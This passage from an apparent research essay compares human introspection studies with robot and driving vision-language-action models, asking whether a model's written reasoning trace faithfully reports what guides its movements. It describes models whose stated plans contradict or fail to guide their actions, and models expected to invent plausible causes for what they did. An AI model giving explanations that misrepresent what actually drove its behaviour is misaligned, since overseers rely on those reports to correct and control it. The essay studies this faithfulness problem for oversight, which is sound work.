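The main objection is that people can pass this test. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of them, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot, and then reported how much weight they had given each one. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the correlations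 only slightly. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid to be accurate did worse than the person who made them.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that people have no special knowledge of how they choose. But the participants were shown the attributes and had reason to think about each one, whereas the people judging stockings had no reason to think about position. Someone may know very well how they weighed what they considered and still overlook an influence they never considered. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tests knowledge of the causes of a decision, which is different from introspection of the process of deciding. Even if that is right, an overseer usually needs to know the causes.

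The comparison with outsiders would also work for a driving model. An overseer could ask the model why it braked, then show the same video to a second model and ask why a car might have braked there. Removing each suggested cause from the scene would show which answers were correct. If the second model was right just as often, the first model's explanations would be no better than informed guesses.

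### Silence and invention

Some people who lack information say so. DF, for example, accurately denies seeing shapes. PS, a split-brain patient, instead explained a choice whose cause he could not report. His surgery alone does not account for his answer, since split-brain patients also often say they saw nothing.

When the experimenters placed an object in TJ's left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing, although she could use that hand to locate touches on its own fingers perfectly. When she could not arrange coloured blocks into a simple square with her right hand, she said that there was something wrong with her vision. She then copied five of six patterns correctly with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues tried only two patterns with her right hand and describe her remark as an anecdote, but her responses suggest that the same person can report nothing in one case and invent an explanation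 in another.

In the touch task, TJ had to name an object for which her speech had no evidence, so "nothing" was a natural answer. With the blocks, she could see her hand failing, and poor eyesight would explain it. PS could also see something to explain, his hand on the shovel. Someone who asks "why did you choose that?" assumes that there was a reason and that the other person knows it. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* points out that PS could have said "I don't know". But people rarely expect to be ignorant of their own reasons.

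Healthy people show a similar contrast. Nisbett and Wilson observe that people who have just recalled their mother's maiden name usually can't say how they did it, but will readily explain why they like a friend. They also describe Norman Maier's experiment, in which people had to hold two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. When asked where the idea came from, some said it just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees.

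What people think they ought to know may therefore affect their explanations as much as what they do know. None of these studies varied the question while holding the missing information constant, so this remains a hypothesis. It predicts that a robot whose text lacks the cause of a movement will still give a plausible cause when asked for one, especially if it has already moved. If its instructions say that "I can't tell" is an acceptable answer, it should invent fewer causes, even with no more information in its text. The prediction would fail if the robot admitted ignorance only when the cause was missing from its text, however the question was worded. In that case, an overseer could treat its explanations as informative.

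## How robot models connect language to movement

A robot's text may leave out the cause of a movement either because information about the cause never reached the part of the model that generates text, or because training didn't teach the model to mention it. Engineers know every connection in a model, so they can sometimes rule out the first explanation. But they can't tell from a diagram how much information a connection carries, as the case of the split-brain patient BT suggests.

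### Three designs

Language models produce text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The simplest way to make such a model move a robot is to add movements to the vocabulary. OpenVLA, for example, outputs each step of movement as seven tokens (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026, *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*).

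*MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a newer model whose backbone first learns to predict movements the same way it predicts words. A compression scheme turns each run of movement into a short string of action tokens, which the backbone predicts one after another. At this stage, one network produces both words and movements in a single stream. The engineers later attach an action expert that produces smoother movements, because training it with the backbone from the start makes learning unnecessarily difficult.

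The company Physical Intelligence also uses a separate expert in π0.7, a successor to π0.5. The backbone has about 4 billion parameters and the expert has 860 million (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). The expert draws on the backbone's internal states and produces 50 steps of movement at a time. Training corrects errors in these movements by adjusting only the expert, because letting the corrections reach the backbone can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. The backbone learns about movement separately, by predicting action tokens. π0.7 also receives short written instructions such as "open the fridge door", which can come from a person or from a second model with the same architecture.

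In a third design, everything the movement depends on passes through a single internal token. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version to compare backbones. It places an extra token after the images and the instruction. The backbone computes a summary of both at that position, and a small network turns the summary into a sequence of movements. The driving model ORION similarly passes a planning token from its language model to a separate planner. Such a token is a long list of numbers, so it can encode the position of a handle that the model's text never mentions.

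Google DeepMind goes further and divides the work between two separate models. In November, Parada (2026) announced the company's newest VLA in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them with 96 per cent success. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

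Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes an embodied reasoning (ER) model that talks to people and plans, then hands the movement to whichever vision-language-action model (VLA) the robot uses. Google DeepMind (2026) lists text as the ER model's only output. The plan a person reads therefore comes from a model that does not move the arm. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists both text and action as outputs of an earlier VLA in the same family.

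MolmoBot is a useful case because information flows only from its backbone to its action expert. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes how each layer of the expert takes in the internal states of the matching backbone layer. Only the expert receives the positions of the arm's joints, whereas π0.7 feeds them to its backbone. MolmoBot performs well, with 79.2 per cent success at picking up and placing real objects after training only in simulation. But if engineers had its backbone write reports, those reports could not draw on anything the expert had computed. The backbone could only predict the movement from the images, or describe it once the cameras had recorded it.

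### Measuring what the text leaves out

Information theory offers a way to measure how much guides a movement without appearing in the text. Let $O$ be the scene, $Z$ the trace and $A$ the action. The unreported information is

$$I(A;O\mid Z) = H(A\mid Z) - H(A\mid O,Z)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The first term is someone's uncertainty about the action after reading the trace, and the second is their uncertainty after also seeing the scene. The difference is how much seeing the scene reduces uncertainty about the action for someone who has already read the trace.

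Suppose a cupboard's handle is in one of eight equally likely places. Finding it takes three yes-or-no questions, so its position amounts to 3 bits of information. The trace specifies only whether the handle is on the left or the right, which is 1 bit, yet the robot's hand goes to the correct place every time. The trace leaves four possible places, so 2 bits guided the hand without appearing in the text. If the action depended only on the trace, there would be no unreported information, and the robot would have to guess among the four places and would succeed one time in four.

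This figure measures only omission. It does not show whether the movement depends on the trace, because it is 2 bits whether the model uses "left" from the trace to move the hand or works it out again from the images. It also does not show whether the trace is true. A model that always wrote "left" when the handle was on the right would score 2 bits too, because a reader who had noticed the pattern could decode it. The model might still give the exact position if asked, as GY could often locate things he said he had not seen.

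The unreported information also explains why training tends to preserve a direct path from the images to the movement. Engineers usually train a robot to copy demonstrations and reward it for giving a high probability to the movement that the demonstrator made. If $A$ is that movement, a model that has only the trace can at best reduce its average error, measured in bits, to $H(A\mid Z)$. A model that also has the images can reduce it to $H(A\mid O,Z)$. The difference is the unreported information. In the cupboard example, cutting off the images would add 2 bits of error to every reach, and training would favour any connection that avoided this error. Flow matching uses an approximation to this score, but it favours the direct path for the same reason.

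Ai and colleagues note that the instruction "open the fridge door" does not specify how to grasp the handle. They address this mainly with images, though engineers could also write more detailed text. A separate model generates images of what the cameras should show a few seconds later, and π0.7 can receive these images along with the instruction.

Longer text would also be of limited use to a person. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite estimates that people read at 28 to 45 bits per second. A robot that sets seven numbers fifty times a second, each from 256 possible values, could produce up to 2,800 bits per second. The actual information rate is much lower because neighbouring points on a smooth path are nearly the same, but a full account of the movement would probably still be too much to read while the robot moved.

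When a robot model's actions can draw directly on the images, its text trace can be unnecessary as well as incomplete. The model writes the trace from the images and the instruction, so the trace seldom contains much that the model could not get from them again. Xie and Alanwar tested whether models follow instructions that are redundant in this way. One model followed the instruction on 97 per cent of trials when only the instruction identified the task. When the layout of the scene had always identified the task during training, the same model never followed the new instruction after the researchers swapped it. π0.5 followed the swapped instruction on 28 per cent of the same episodes and completed neither task on 42 per cent, so the outcome also depends on training. Models may ignore redundant traces too, though these experiments did not test that.

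### Writing one task's states into another

If one part of a model chooses the goal and another shapes the movement, interfering with each should have a different effect. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, with more than 420,000 runs across five VLA architectures and one architecture without language. They recorded a model's internal states during one task, then wrote those states into the same model while it faced a different scene and instruction.

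Researchers replaced the states of two late layers in π0.5's action expert with states recorded during another task. The arm then followed the recorded task's path in 99.6 per cent of episodes and completed the task in front of it in only 2.6 per cent. Random numbers of the same overall size disrupted the movement but did not make the arm follow the recorded path. The method also worked on a physical arm, which carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 when the researchers reversed the pair, but never did so without the injected states.

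The researchers then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block or closed its gripper on nothing. The expert's states seem to have specified where to go, with no further check on what was there. Grant and colleagues did not collect verbal reports. But they had not changed the backbone, so any text it produced as the arm started moving would presumably have been about the instructed task.

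The researchers compared the expert and the backbone most directly in SmolVLA, a much smaller model. When they injected states into the expert, the arm reached for the wrong places. In cases where its movement clearly matched one task better than the other, the better match was the recorded task 78.6 per cent of the time. When they injected states into the backbone, the arm mostly stalled until time ran out, and the figure was 25.6 per cent. GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of GR00T N1.7, gave a less consistent result. The recorded task was the better match in 57.0 per cent of clear cases when the researchers compared the commands, but in 6.7 per cent when they compared the hand's velocity.

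Probes supported the division only in part. In SmolVLA, they recovered the true state of the simulation about four and a half times as well from the expert as from the backbone. In π0.5, they identified the goal 76.4 per cent of the time from the backbone and 62.6 per cent from the expert. Each of these two models showed one half of the expected pattern, and the difference for goals was modest. Editing the backbone's states at the positions that normally hold the instruction gave stronger evidence. In four of the five VLAs, this edit made the robot pursue the right goal when it had no instruction. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, has no separate backbone pathway to edit.

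A model can also encode an instruction and fail to act on it. In all five VLAs, probes identified what kind of instruction the model had received with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. IG's grasping failed in a similar way, since she could show how wide a block was but did not use that width when she grasped it.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports more detailed probes of MolmoBot. Although the backbone never receives the joint positions, a probe could locate the robot's hand from the backbone's states to within the width of the gripper. Probes could also estimate the distance to the target, with a typical error of 1.3 centimetres at close range and 3.6 centimetres farther away. The model encoded the two ranges in almost entirely separate sets of internal directions,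 and erasing one set left distances in the other range readable. Another probe correctly identified whether the gripper was touching the target 91.3 per cent of the time.

A trace usually leaves out these kinds of detail, so an omission does not necessarily mean that the backbone lacks the information. However, a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, let alone that the model could express it in words.

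MolmoBot's expert provides a better example of a cause that text might miss. The expert seems to infer from the arm's motion whether the arm is reaching, grasping or placing. When the researchers froze the arm during a reach, the probe's reading shifted towards grasping, and the model issued more commands to close the gripper. The backbone never receives this mistaken estimate. It could detect from the images that the gripper was closing too early, but it would have no direct information about the cause.

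### Answering questions and controlling an arm

A robot may also answer badly because learning to move has damaged its ability to use language. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) compared PaliGemma, a vision-language model, with two robot models built on it, π0.5 and π0-FAST. On a standard set of questions about photographs, PaliGemma scored 53.8, π0.5 scored 8.2 and π0-FAST, which produces actions as tokens, scored 9.9. When asked to describe a scene, π0.5 produced fragments such as "Kitchen pan".

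Aissi and colleagues restored much of this ability by combining the weights of PaliGemma and π0.5. They split the weight changes from robot training into many small components and learned how much of each to keep. The combined model scored 48.7 on the questions, and its success rates on three sets of simulated tasks stayed within three percentage points of the original's. Good control evidently does not require losing so much language ability.

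This complicates any comparison with DF, whose speech and colour vision were largely normal. If a robot can't say how wide a handle is, a researcher should first check whether it can say what colour the handle is. If it can't do either, it has a general problem with answering questions, and its failure to report width is weak evidence about how its language and movement connect.

Even a backbone with intact language may answer questions well but control an arm poorly. Zhang and colleagues put nine backbones into their single-token design and trained each on the same robot data. On one simulated benchmark, Calvin, the models that were better at answering questions about images were also better at controlling the arm. On two others, SimplerEnv and Libero, the two abilities had no apparent relationship. The smallest backbone, KosMos-2, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv.

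Training on questions about robot movements improved one model's score on such questions by 60 per cent, but neither this nor any of the other extra training made a model better at moving the arm. Success on SimplerEnv did fall when Zhang and colleagues kept the image-encoding part of the network fixed during robot training, from 47 to 26 per cent for one backbone and from 55 to 13 per cent for another. They conclude that control requires different visual features from those that suit question answering.

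Nine backbones are a small sample, and a comparison between models cannot show a dissociation within any one of them.

### Choosing a target and steering towards it

The two-model design resembles an older proposal about human vision. In *The objects of action and perception* (1998), Goodale and the psychologist Keith Humphrey compared the two visual streams to a semi-automatic robot with a human operator. The operator, who corresponds to the ventral stream, looks at the scene and marks an object, and the robot then uses its own sensors and programs to work out how to pick it up. In *Visual Experience and Motor Action* (2001), the philosopher Andy Clark argued for a related view, that we use conscious vision to choose targets and types of action while other processes control the details of the movement.

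If verbal reports draw on the vision people use to choose targets, they should be good at naming targets and poor at describing how the hand adjusts to them. Gemini Robotics ER and the VLA it directs are almost literally the operator and the robot. The injection experiments also loosely fit this division, because the backbone had more influence over the goal and the expert had more influence over where the arm went.

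But choosing and steering are less separable in some robots than this comparison suggests. A person who has learned to rotate a carrot can also rotate a banana. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards, but it failed when they asked it to rotate the banana. Their own model, which handles the object's location and the skill in separate steps, succeeded.

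Robots also differ from the patients in how the gap between words and movements arises. DF and IG lost abilities through brain damage after years of normal life, whereas a robot that never mentions widths may never have learned to. More training might fix that. Blanking out part of a model is the nearest equivalent to a lesion, but it often destroys too much to be informative. Blanking any single layer of X-VLA, one of the models that Grant and colleagues tested, reduced its success to zero.

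The most important difference is that the expert in π0.7, unlike the dorsal stream, has no visual input of its own and relies on the shared backbone. Anything in the scene that guides the arm must therefore be present somewhere in the backbone, and the model might report it if asked directly. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, propose giving robots a separate, fast visual system for movement, modelled on the dorsal stream. Such a robot might react more quickly, but it would also be more like DF, and its text would be a less reliable guide to what its arm was responding to.

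Training shapes a robot's reports more directly than it shapes a person's. People wrote descriptions of segments of π0.7's training recordings. Someone watching a recording can see which object the arm picked up, but not which features of the image guided the fingers. A model trained on such descriptions learns to describe movements as an onlooker would. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own behavior in much the same way.

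People can correct a reach while it is under way, but π0.7 usually runs at 50 steps a second and carries out 15 or 25 steps of each plan, so it may move for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds based on old images. Zhang and Deng point out that a robot is blind to changes during that time. If a cup moves and the robot's text gives the new position while its arm reaches for the old one, the arm may simply be finishing an outdated plan.

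### Four predictions

The initial prediction was that models with a separate action head would misreport more, and that editing their traces would change their movements less. The wiring gives little reason to expect this. One network can produce both outputs and still ignore its own text, and a separate expert can receive the text along with everything else in the backbone. The human cases and the evidence from inside these models support four more specific predictions:

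1. Reports will omit fine control. If someone moves a handle by a few centimetres, the movement should change while the text stays the same. The prediction fails if the text gives positions, widths and angles about as precisely as the movement follows them.

2. Reports will describe goals better than movements. A robot should be more accurate about which object it is going to pick up than about which way its hand will go or whether its gripper will close. The comparison has to allow for how easy each answer is to guess. The prediction fails if reports of movements are then at least as accurate as reports of goals.

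3. The wiring from trace to action will matter more than the number of heads. A model with a separate expert should follow an edited trace if its design and training made the movement depend on the text. A single network should ignore the edit if it can get what it needs from the images. The prediction fails if single networks consistently follow edited traces and models with separate experts consistently do not, however much their movements otherwise depend on text.

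4. A language output that has learned to explain actions will invent causes rather than stay silent when it lacks the true one, particularly in a model that acts first and explains afterwards. The prediction fails if the model usually admits that it cannot tell when the cause is missing, and names the cause correctly when it is available.

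## A robot arm that writes its plan before it moves

DeepThinkVLA, the robot model that tends to close its gripper when it has written that it will release an object, has 2.9 billion parameters and writes a new trace before every ten steps of movement. Karnik and colleagues found that correcting its traces did not help it finish tasks, but another group found that a correct trace restored more than half of the success lost to a wrong instruction.

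### Where the traces come from

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced traces of this kind in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained OpenVLA to write several things before each movement: a plan, the current subtask, a direction such as "move left", and the positions of the gripper and objects. Software generated the training examples. It worked out the direction from where the robot went in the next four steps of a recording, and a language model added the plan. On tasks that differed from the training data, OpenVLA's success rate was 28 percentage points higher with traces than without them.

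Zawalski and colleagues also let people correct the robot's written traces. On the hardest tasks, the robot had succeeded 32 per cent of the time. When a person could interrupt once per attempt, for example to point out where the screwdriver was, success rose to 80 per cent. ChatGPT rewrote the trace after each correction, and the robot kept the new version for five steps. But people were giving the robot information it had lacked, so the result does not show how much the robot's own traces guide its actions. They warned that a model could state a plan and then deviate from it, although they found that the traces often matched the actions.

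To train DeepThinkVLA, Yin and colleagues selected the frames of each recording in which the gripper opened or closed. A large vision-language model described the scene in each frame and named the next subgoal, and a smaller model wrote the text for the frames in between. DeepThinkVLA learned to reproduce this text and the recorded movements. Further training in simulation rewarded it for finishing the task and, by a smaller amount, for formatting the text correctly, but not for making the text true.

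Yin and colleagues argue that practising for reward made the movements depend on the text. Restricting the robot's joints, which forced it to move in unfamiliar ways, lowered success by 32.0 points before this stage of training and by 24.4 points after it. Under the same restriction, blanking out the trace lowered success by 4.3 points before the practice and 3.8 after. The practice made the robot more robust, but these figures are not evidence that it made the robot rely more on its text.

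### Truer text, same success

Karnik and colleagues distinguish between correctable and actionable traces. A trace is correctable if someone can detect unreliable text and improve it while the model is writing. It is actionable if such corrections change the model's behaviour meaningfully and in the intended direction. Actionability therefore requires the robot's behaviour to depend on the trace, whereas a trace can be correctable even if the robot ignores it.

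TRUST is a separate model trained to look at the images and an unfinished trace and estimate whether the finished trace will be correct. When the estimate is too low, TRUST makes DeepThinkVLA more likely to choose next words that lead to a correct trace. TRUST changes only the text that DeepThinkVLA writes. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, judged whether the traces were correct.

DeepThinkVLA's text became much more accurate after correction. Correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, and correct claims about what to do next rose from 68.8 to 85.9 per cent. Before correction, the text already named objects correctly 94.4 per cent of the time. This fits the prediction that reports describe goals better than movements, though the instruction often supplies the object's name.

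The better text did not make the robot more successful. Karnik and colleagues ran 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated household tasks with added distractions and altered lighting and textures. The robot finished 78.86 per cent of them with its own text and 78.26 per cent with TRUST. Switching to TRUST changed the outcome of 145 episodes, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

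The robot's fingers rarely moved as its written plan described. About 81 per cent of traces included an intention to grasp or release something. Over the next ten steps, the fingers moved in the stated direction in 9.0 per cent of these traces, moved in the opposite direction in 14.9 per cent, and moved 2 millimetres or less in the other 76.1 per cent. Most of the contradictions came from planned releases, where the fingers opened in 8.7 per cent of cases and closed in 23.7 per cent.

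With TRUST, the fingers' actions matched the text in 14.0 per cent of cases and contradicted it in 10.4 per cent. Agreement had improved, but the fingers moved about as often as before and the robot did not finish more tasks than before. The most likely explanation is that the text had become a better description of the fingers' actions without starting to guide them.

### Nonsense works as well as the truth

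Editing the written trace directly tests whether the arm's actions depend on it. Karnik and colleagues ran the same 100 episodes with eight kinds of text. The last column gives the share of edited ten-step blocks in which the gripper command differed from that in the original run.

| Text the robot received | Tasks finished (%) | Different gripper command (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trace | 86 | – |
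| Correct trace | 89 | 19.1 |
| Claims about holding an object reversed | 87 | 26.7 |
| Object names changed | 87 | 25.8 |
| Spatial claims changed | 88 | 24.2 |
| Intended action reversed | 91 | 18.8 |
| Gibberish | 90 | 22.2 |
| No text | 91 | 18.6 |

The robot succeeded about as often with gibberish or no text as it did with a correct trace. No difference was statistically reliable, though with only 100 episodes the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points. If the robot had carried out the reversed intentions, releasing objects when it should grasp them, its success rate would have fallen by far more than that.

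Editing the text changed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the gripper commands, so the text had some influence. Some of these changes may be indirect, because one altered movement changes what the robot sees next. The changes did not follow the meaning of the text, since changing "grasp" to "release" altered fewer commands than gibberish did. No edit detectably changed how close the hand came to the target, and the largest average difference was 1.3 millimetres.

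Yin and colleagues also found that the robot performed almost as well without its written trace. On the standard LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 96.8 per cent of the time with the trace and 96.5 per cent with the trace blanked out. A version that had never learned to write traces succeeded 93.8 per cent of the time, compared with 97.0 per cent for the full model after the same practice. The traces therefore seem to help mainly while the model is learning.

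*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a much larger collection of robot recordings. Its model, ERVLA, learns from traces but can act without writing any. The study also compared different kinds of text on a difficult benchmark where the robot succeeded 19.0 per cent of the time without traces. Adding descriptions of movement raised success by 4.1 points, while adding only goals, plans or subtasks lowered it slightly. DeepThinkVLA's traces consist mostly of subgoals and scene descriptions, and contain few of the movement descriptions that helped most.

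### A car that slows down when its text changes

The same method had more effect on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters. In one example from Karnik and colleagues, the car is about to turn left at a yellow arrow, but the model's text refers to the green light for traffic going straight and includes an instruction to accelerate. When the researchers substituted text about the yellow arrow, the model planned to slow towards a stop. The average distance between the best of six planned paths and the recorded path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

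TRUST raised the share of correct traces from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. In 300 difficult simulated clips, it reduced the collision rate from 15.33 to 10.67 per cent. The number of statements the model wrote about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total loss of speed after such statements grew from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second.

The speed totals are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers compared the car's speed at each statement with the lowest of three readings over the following second. The lowest of several readings tends to show a drop even when the speed is only fluctuating, and more statements add more of these small drops to the total. The fall in the car's average excess over the recorded speed, from 2.57 to 2.27 metres per second, is more informative.

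The collision result also needs some caution, because the 300 clips were those in which the car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path without TRUST. Some of those runs may have been unlucky and would have gone better on a second attempt anyway. Across all 888 clips, the collision rate fell only from 16.22 to 15.32 per cent, not a reliable change. These percentages imply that collisions in the other 588 clips rose from 98 to 104. However, luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the collision rate in the difficult clips stayed at 15.33 per cent when the researchers instead let the model write four traces and used the best one.

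Correcting Alpamayo 1.5's text changed its driving, at least in difficult scenes. Alpamayo-R1, from the same family, passes its text to a separate part of the model that plans the path. If Alpamayo 1.5 works the same way, a model with a separate action output followed its text better than DeepThinkVLA, which has only one network. That would count against the idea that separate outputs cause a model's movements to stop matching its words, though one driving model cannot show how common it is for corrected text to change a model's actions.

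### When the instruction names the wrong object

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that DeepThinkVLA's traces can matter a great deal. They used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks set in the same scene. The robot might have to turn on the stove, open a drawer or put the wine bottle on a rack, and the images do not show which task it has been given.

In the other three sets of LIBERO tasks, the robot depends less on the instruction. In LIBERO-Object it always puts something in a basket, and the instruction only identifies the object. In LIBERO-Spatial it always puts a bowl on a plate, and the instruction specifies which of two identical bowls to use. LIBERO-Long spreads its ten tasks over nine scenes, so the robot can usually infer the task from the scene.

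Trinh and colleagues wrote a program that replaces the names of objects, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied it to the instruction, the trace, both or neither, and ran 600 episodes of each:

| Instruction | Trace | Tasks finished (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3 |
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction, then altered | 76.5 |
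| Wrong | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5 |
| Wrong | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3 |

For the last row, the model wrote a trace from the current images and the correct instruction. The researchers then gave it that trace with the wrong instruction and had it generate its movements. They repeated this every ten steps.

With the same wrong instruction and starting positions, the correct trace raised success by 47.8 points. It helped on all ten tasks, with gains ranging from 10.0 points for putting the wine bottle on the rack to 86.7 for turning on the stove. Because the robot depends on the trace, wrong text can also lead it away from a correct instruction.

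Before running the last condition, Trinh and colleagues predicted that the correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the 97.3 per cent the robot achieved with everything correct, but the gap was 38.0 points. They had expected the trace to supply almost all the information about which object to use, and it evidently did not. The wrong instruction may have influenced the movements directly, or the robot may have done badly because its two texts disagreed. The method of inserting the trace may also have lowered the success rate, since it duplicated the markers around the text. The researchers checked this at only one moment of one task, where the effect on the first movement was small.

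The size of the gain is also uncertain because supplying the correct trace removed a wrong one, and Trinh and colleagues did not test the wrong instruction without a trace. Even the wrong instruction "turn on the milk" contains a clue, because the stove is the only thing in the scene that the robot can turn on. That clue might be enough for a robot with no misleading trace to follow. A test without a trace would show how much of the gain came from the correct text itself.

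### What the text can change

The two sets of results are mostly compatible. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the robot could get its goal from the instruction and see from the images whether it was holding anything. The trace therefore added little information. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, only the trace named the right object, and the robot used it. Even on LIBERO-Goal, Yin and colleagues found that the robot succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time without a trace when the instruction was correct.

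The text seems to matter when only language can identify the goal and the instruction gives the wrong one, while the images largely control the fingers. This fits Xie and Alanwar's finding that a model can ignore an instruction if, during training, the scene always showed which task to do.

But this explanation does not cover the effect of nonsense. In tests by Yin and colleagues, random text reduced the robot's success on LIBERO-Goal to 60.2 per cent, even though the instruction was correct. Karnik and colleagues found no drop with gibberish. They pooled different tasks, which could hide a drop on one kind. But if a quarter of their 100 episodes had been LIBERO-Goal tasks, a drop as large as the one Yin and colleagues found would have lowered the overall figure by about 9 points, and a drop of more than 1 point would be outside their margin of error. Perhaps few of the episodes were LIBERO-Goal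 tasks, or the two groups' nonsense differed in some way that matters, such as whether it contained the names of objects. Changing the object names in the trace also lowered success in one study but not in the other.

Another small robot model depends much more on its text. *CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 0.9 billion parameters that writes one plan for the whole task and a short progress note before every eight steps. Replacing the plan with an empty or contradictory one lowered the success rate by 40 to 45 points. An empty plan does not name a wrong goal, so some of the drop may come from giving the model a kind of input it had not learned to handle. Even so, DeepThinkVLA's ability to perform about as well without its text is clearly not a general feature of models that use one network for words and movements.

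### Is the text about a later movement?

Timing may partly explain the low agreement between DeepThinkVLA's text and its gripper movements. Karnik and colleagues looked for the announced movement in the ten steps after each trace, which last about half a second at the usual speed for these tasks. But the training text named the next subgoal, which can take much longer.

Suppose the robot takes 60 steps to carry a bowl to a drawer and release it, and writes six traces along the way. If it announces the release in all six, its fingers will open only after the last. Even if the robot does exactly what it announces, its fingers will stay still after five of the six traces, or 83 per cent. The 76.1 per cent of intentions that came with no movement is therefore weak evidence that the text is wrong.

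Timing might also explain why the gripper so often closes when the written plan is to release an object. In the training data, the text for a frame in which the gripper changes is already about the next subgoal. If that frame comes just as the fingers start to close on a bowl, the text will be about putting the bowl down while the fingers are still closing, and the measurement would count this as a contradiction. This timing would also explain why releases accounted for most of the contradictions, and why the robot in the cream-cheese example had not yet picked up the box when it wrote that it would place it in the bowl.

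However, timing cannot explain the results of the trace edits. Whether an intention concerns the next half-second or the next five seconds, reversing it in trace after trace should eventually make the robot do the wrong thing, but it did not. About three in ten of DeepThinkVLA's claims that the robot is currently holding something were also wrong, and timing cannot explain these errors because the claims concern the present.

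To test the timing explanation, researchers could ignore any finger movement already under way when the model wrote the trace, and compare the stated intention with the next movement, however much later it starts. If most intentions then matched, the text would indicate fairly well what the robot will do next, but not when. If contradictions were still as common, timing would not explain them. The format Lee and colleagues use would make the comparison easier, because it has separate entries for the gripper's current state and the next action.

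*From Reasoning to Action* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a robot model when its motion matches its own description of the movement. A model could earn that reward by changing either its words or its movements, so researchers would still need to edit the trace to find out whether the words had begun to guide the arm.

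## Driving models whose words and steering can be compared

DeepThinkVLA shows that a single network's actions can be unaffected by the text it generates, but results from one robot model cannot show whether other designs do better. Driving models allow a broader comparison because several of them generate text about the road before planning a path, and they connect the text to the path in different ways. Phrases such as "slow down" or "turn left" are also fairly easy to check against the path. In 2026, groups at Uber and at KAIST, a South Korean university, ran trace edits on these models.

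### How the text reaches the steering

*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) produces words and movements in one stream. It adds 2,048 action tokens to the vocabulary of a 3-billion-parameter language model. Each token stands for a short movement of the car, defined by the change in its position and heading. The model receives images from three cameras, the car's recent motion and a navigation instruction such as "Turn Left". In difficult scenes it generates written reasoning and then action tokens one at a time, each of which can depend on everything generated before it. In easy scenes it generates a fixed phrase instead of the reasoning.

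NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 has an action expert that is separate from its backbone. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the backbone takes in the images and the car's recent motion, then writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its cause, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. The expert uses flow matching to plan the car's path for about the next six seconds, and it can draw on the backbone's internal states for both the images and the text. Alpamayo 1.5 has the same basic design, and its driving changed when Karnik and colleagues corrected its text.

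ORION has a narrower connection. In the design by Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, the model answers questions about the scene and about what the car should do. It then compresses everything into one planning token, and a separate planner turns the token into a path:

$$s \sim p(s \mid x_s, x_h, x_q, x_a), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid s)$$

Here $x_s$ is the current scene, $x_h$ the recent past, $x_q$ the question, $x_a$ the model's own answers, $s$ the planning token and $a$ the path. The planner never receives the answers, so they can affect the path only by changing the planning token.

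In all of these models, both the images and the text can influence the path, so if the text does not affect the steering, the cause is not a missing connection.

### Words that fit the driving without guiding it

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each scene contained one thing that should affect the driving, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a traffic light. To measure agreement, they had three language models classify the speed change the text called for, then compared it with the speed the driving model chose next. Where the text or the speed was ambiguous, they accepted any reasonable match.

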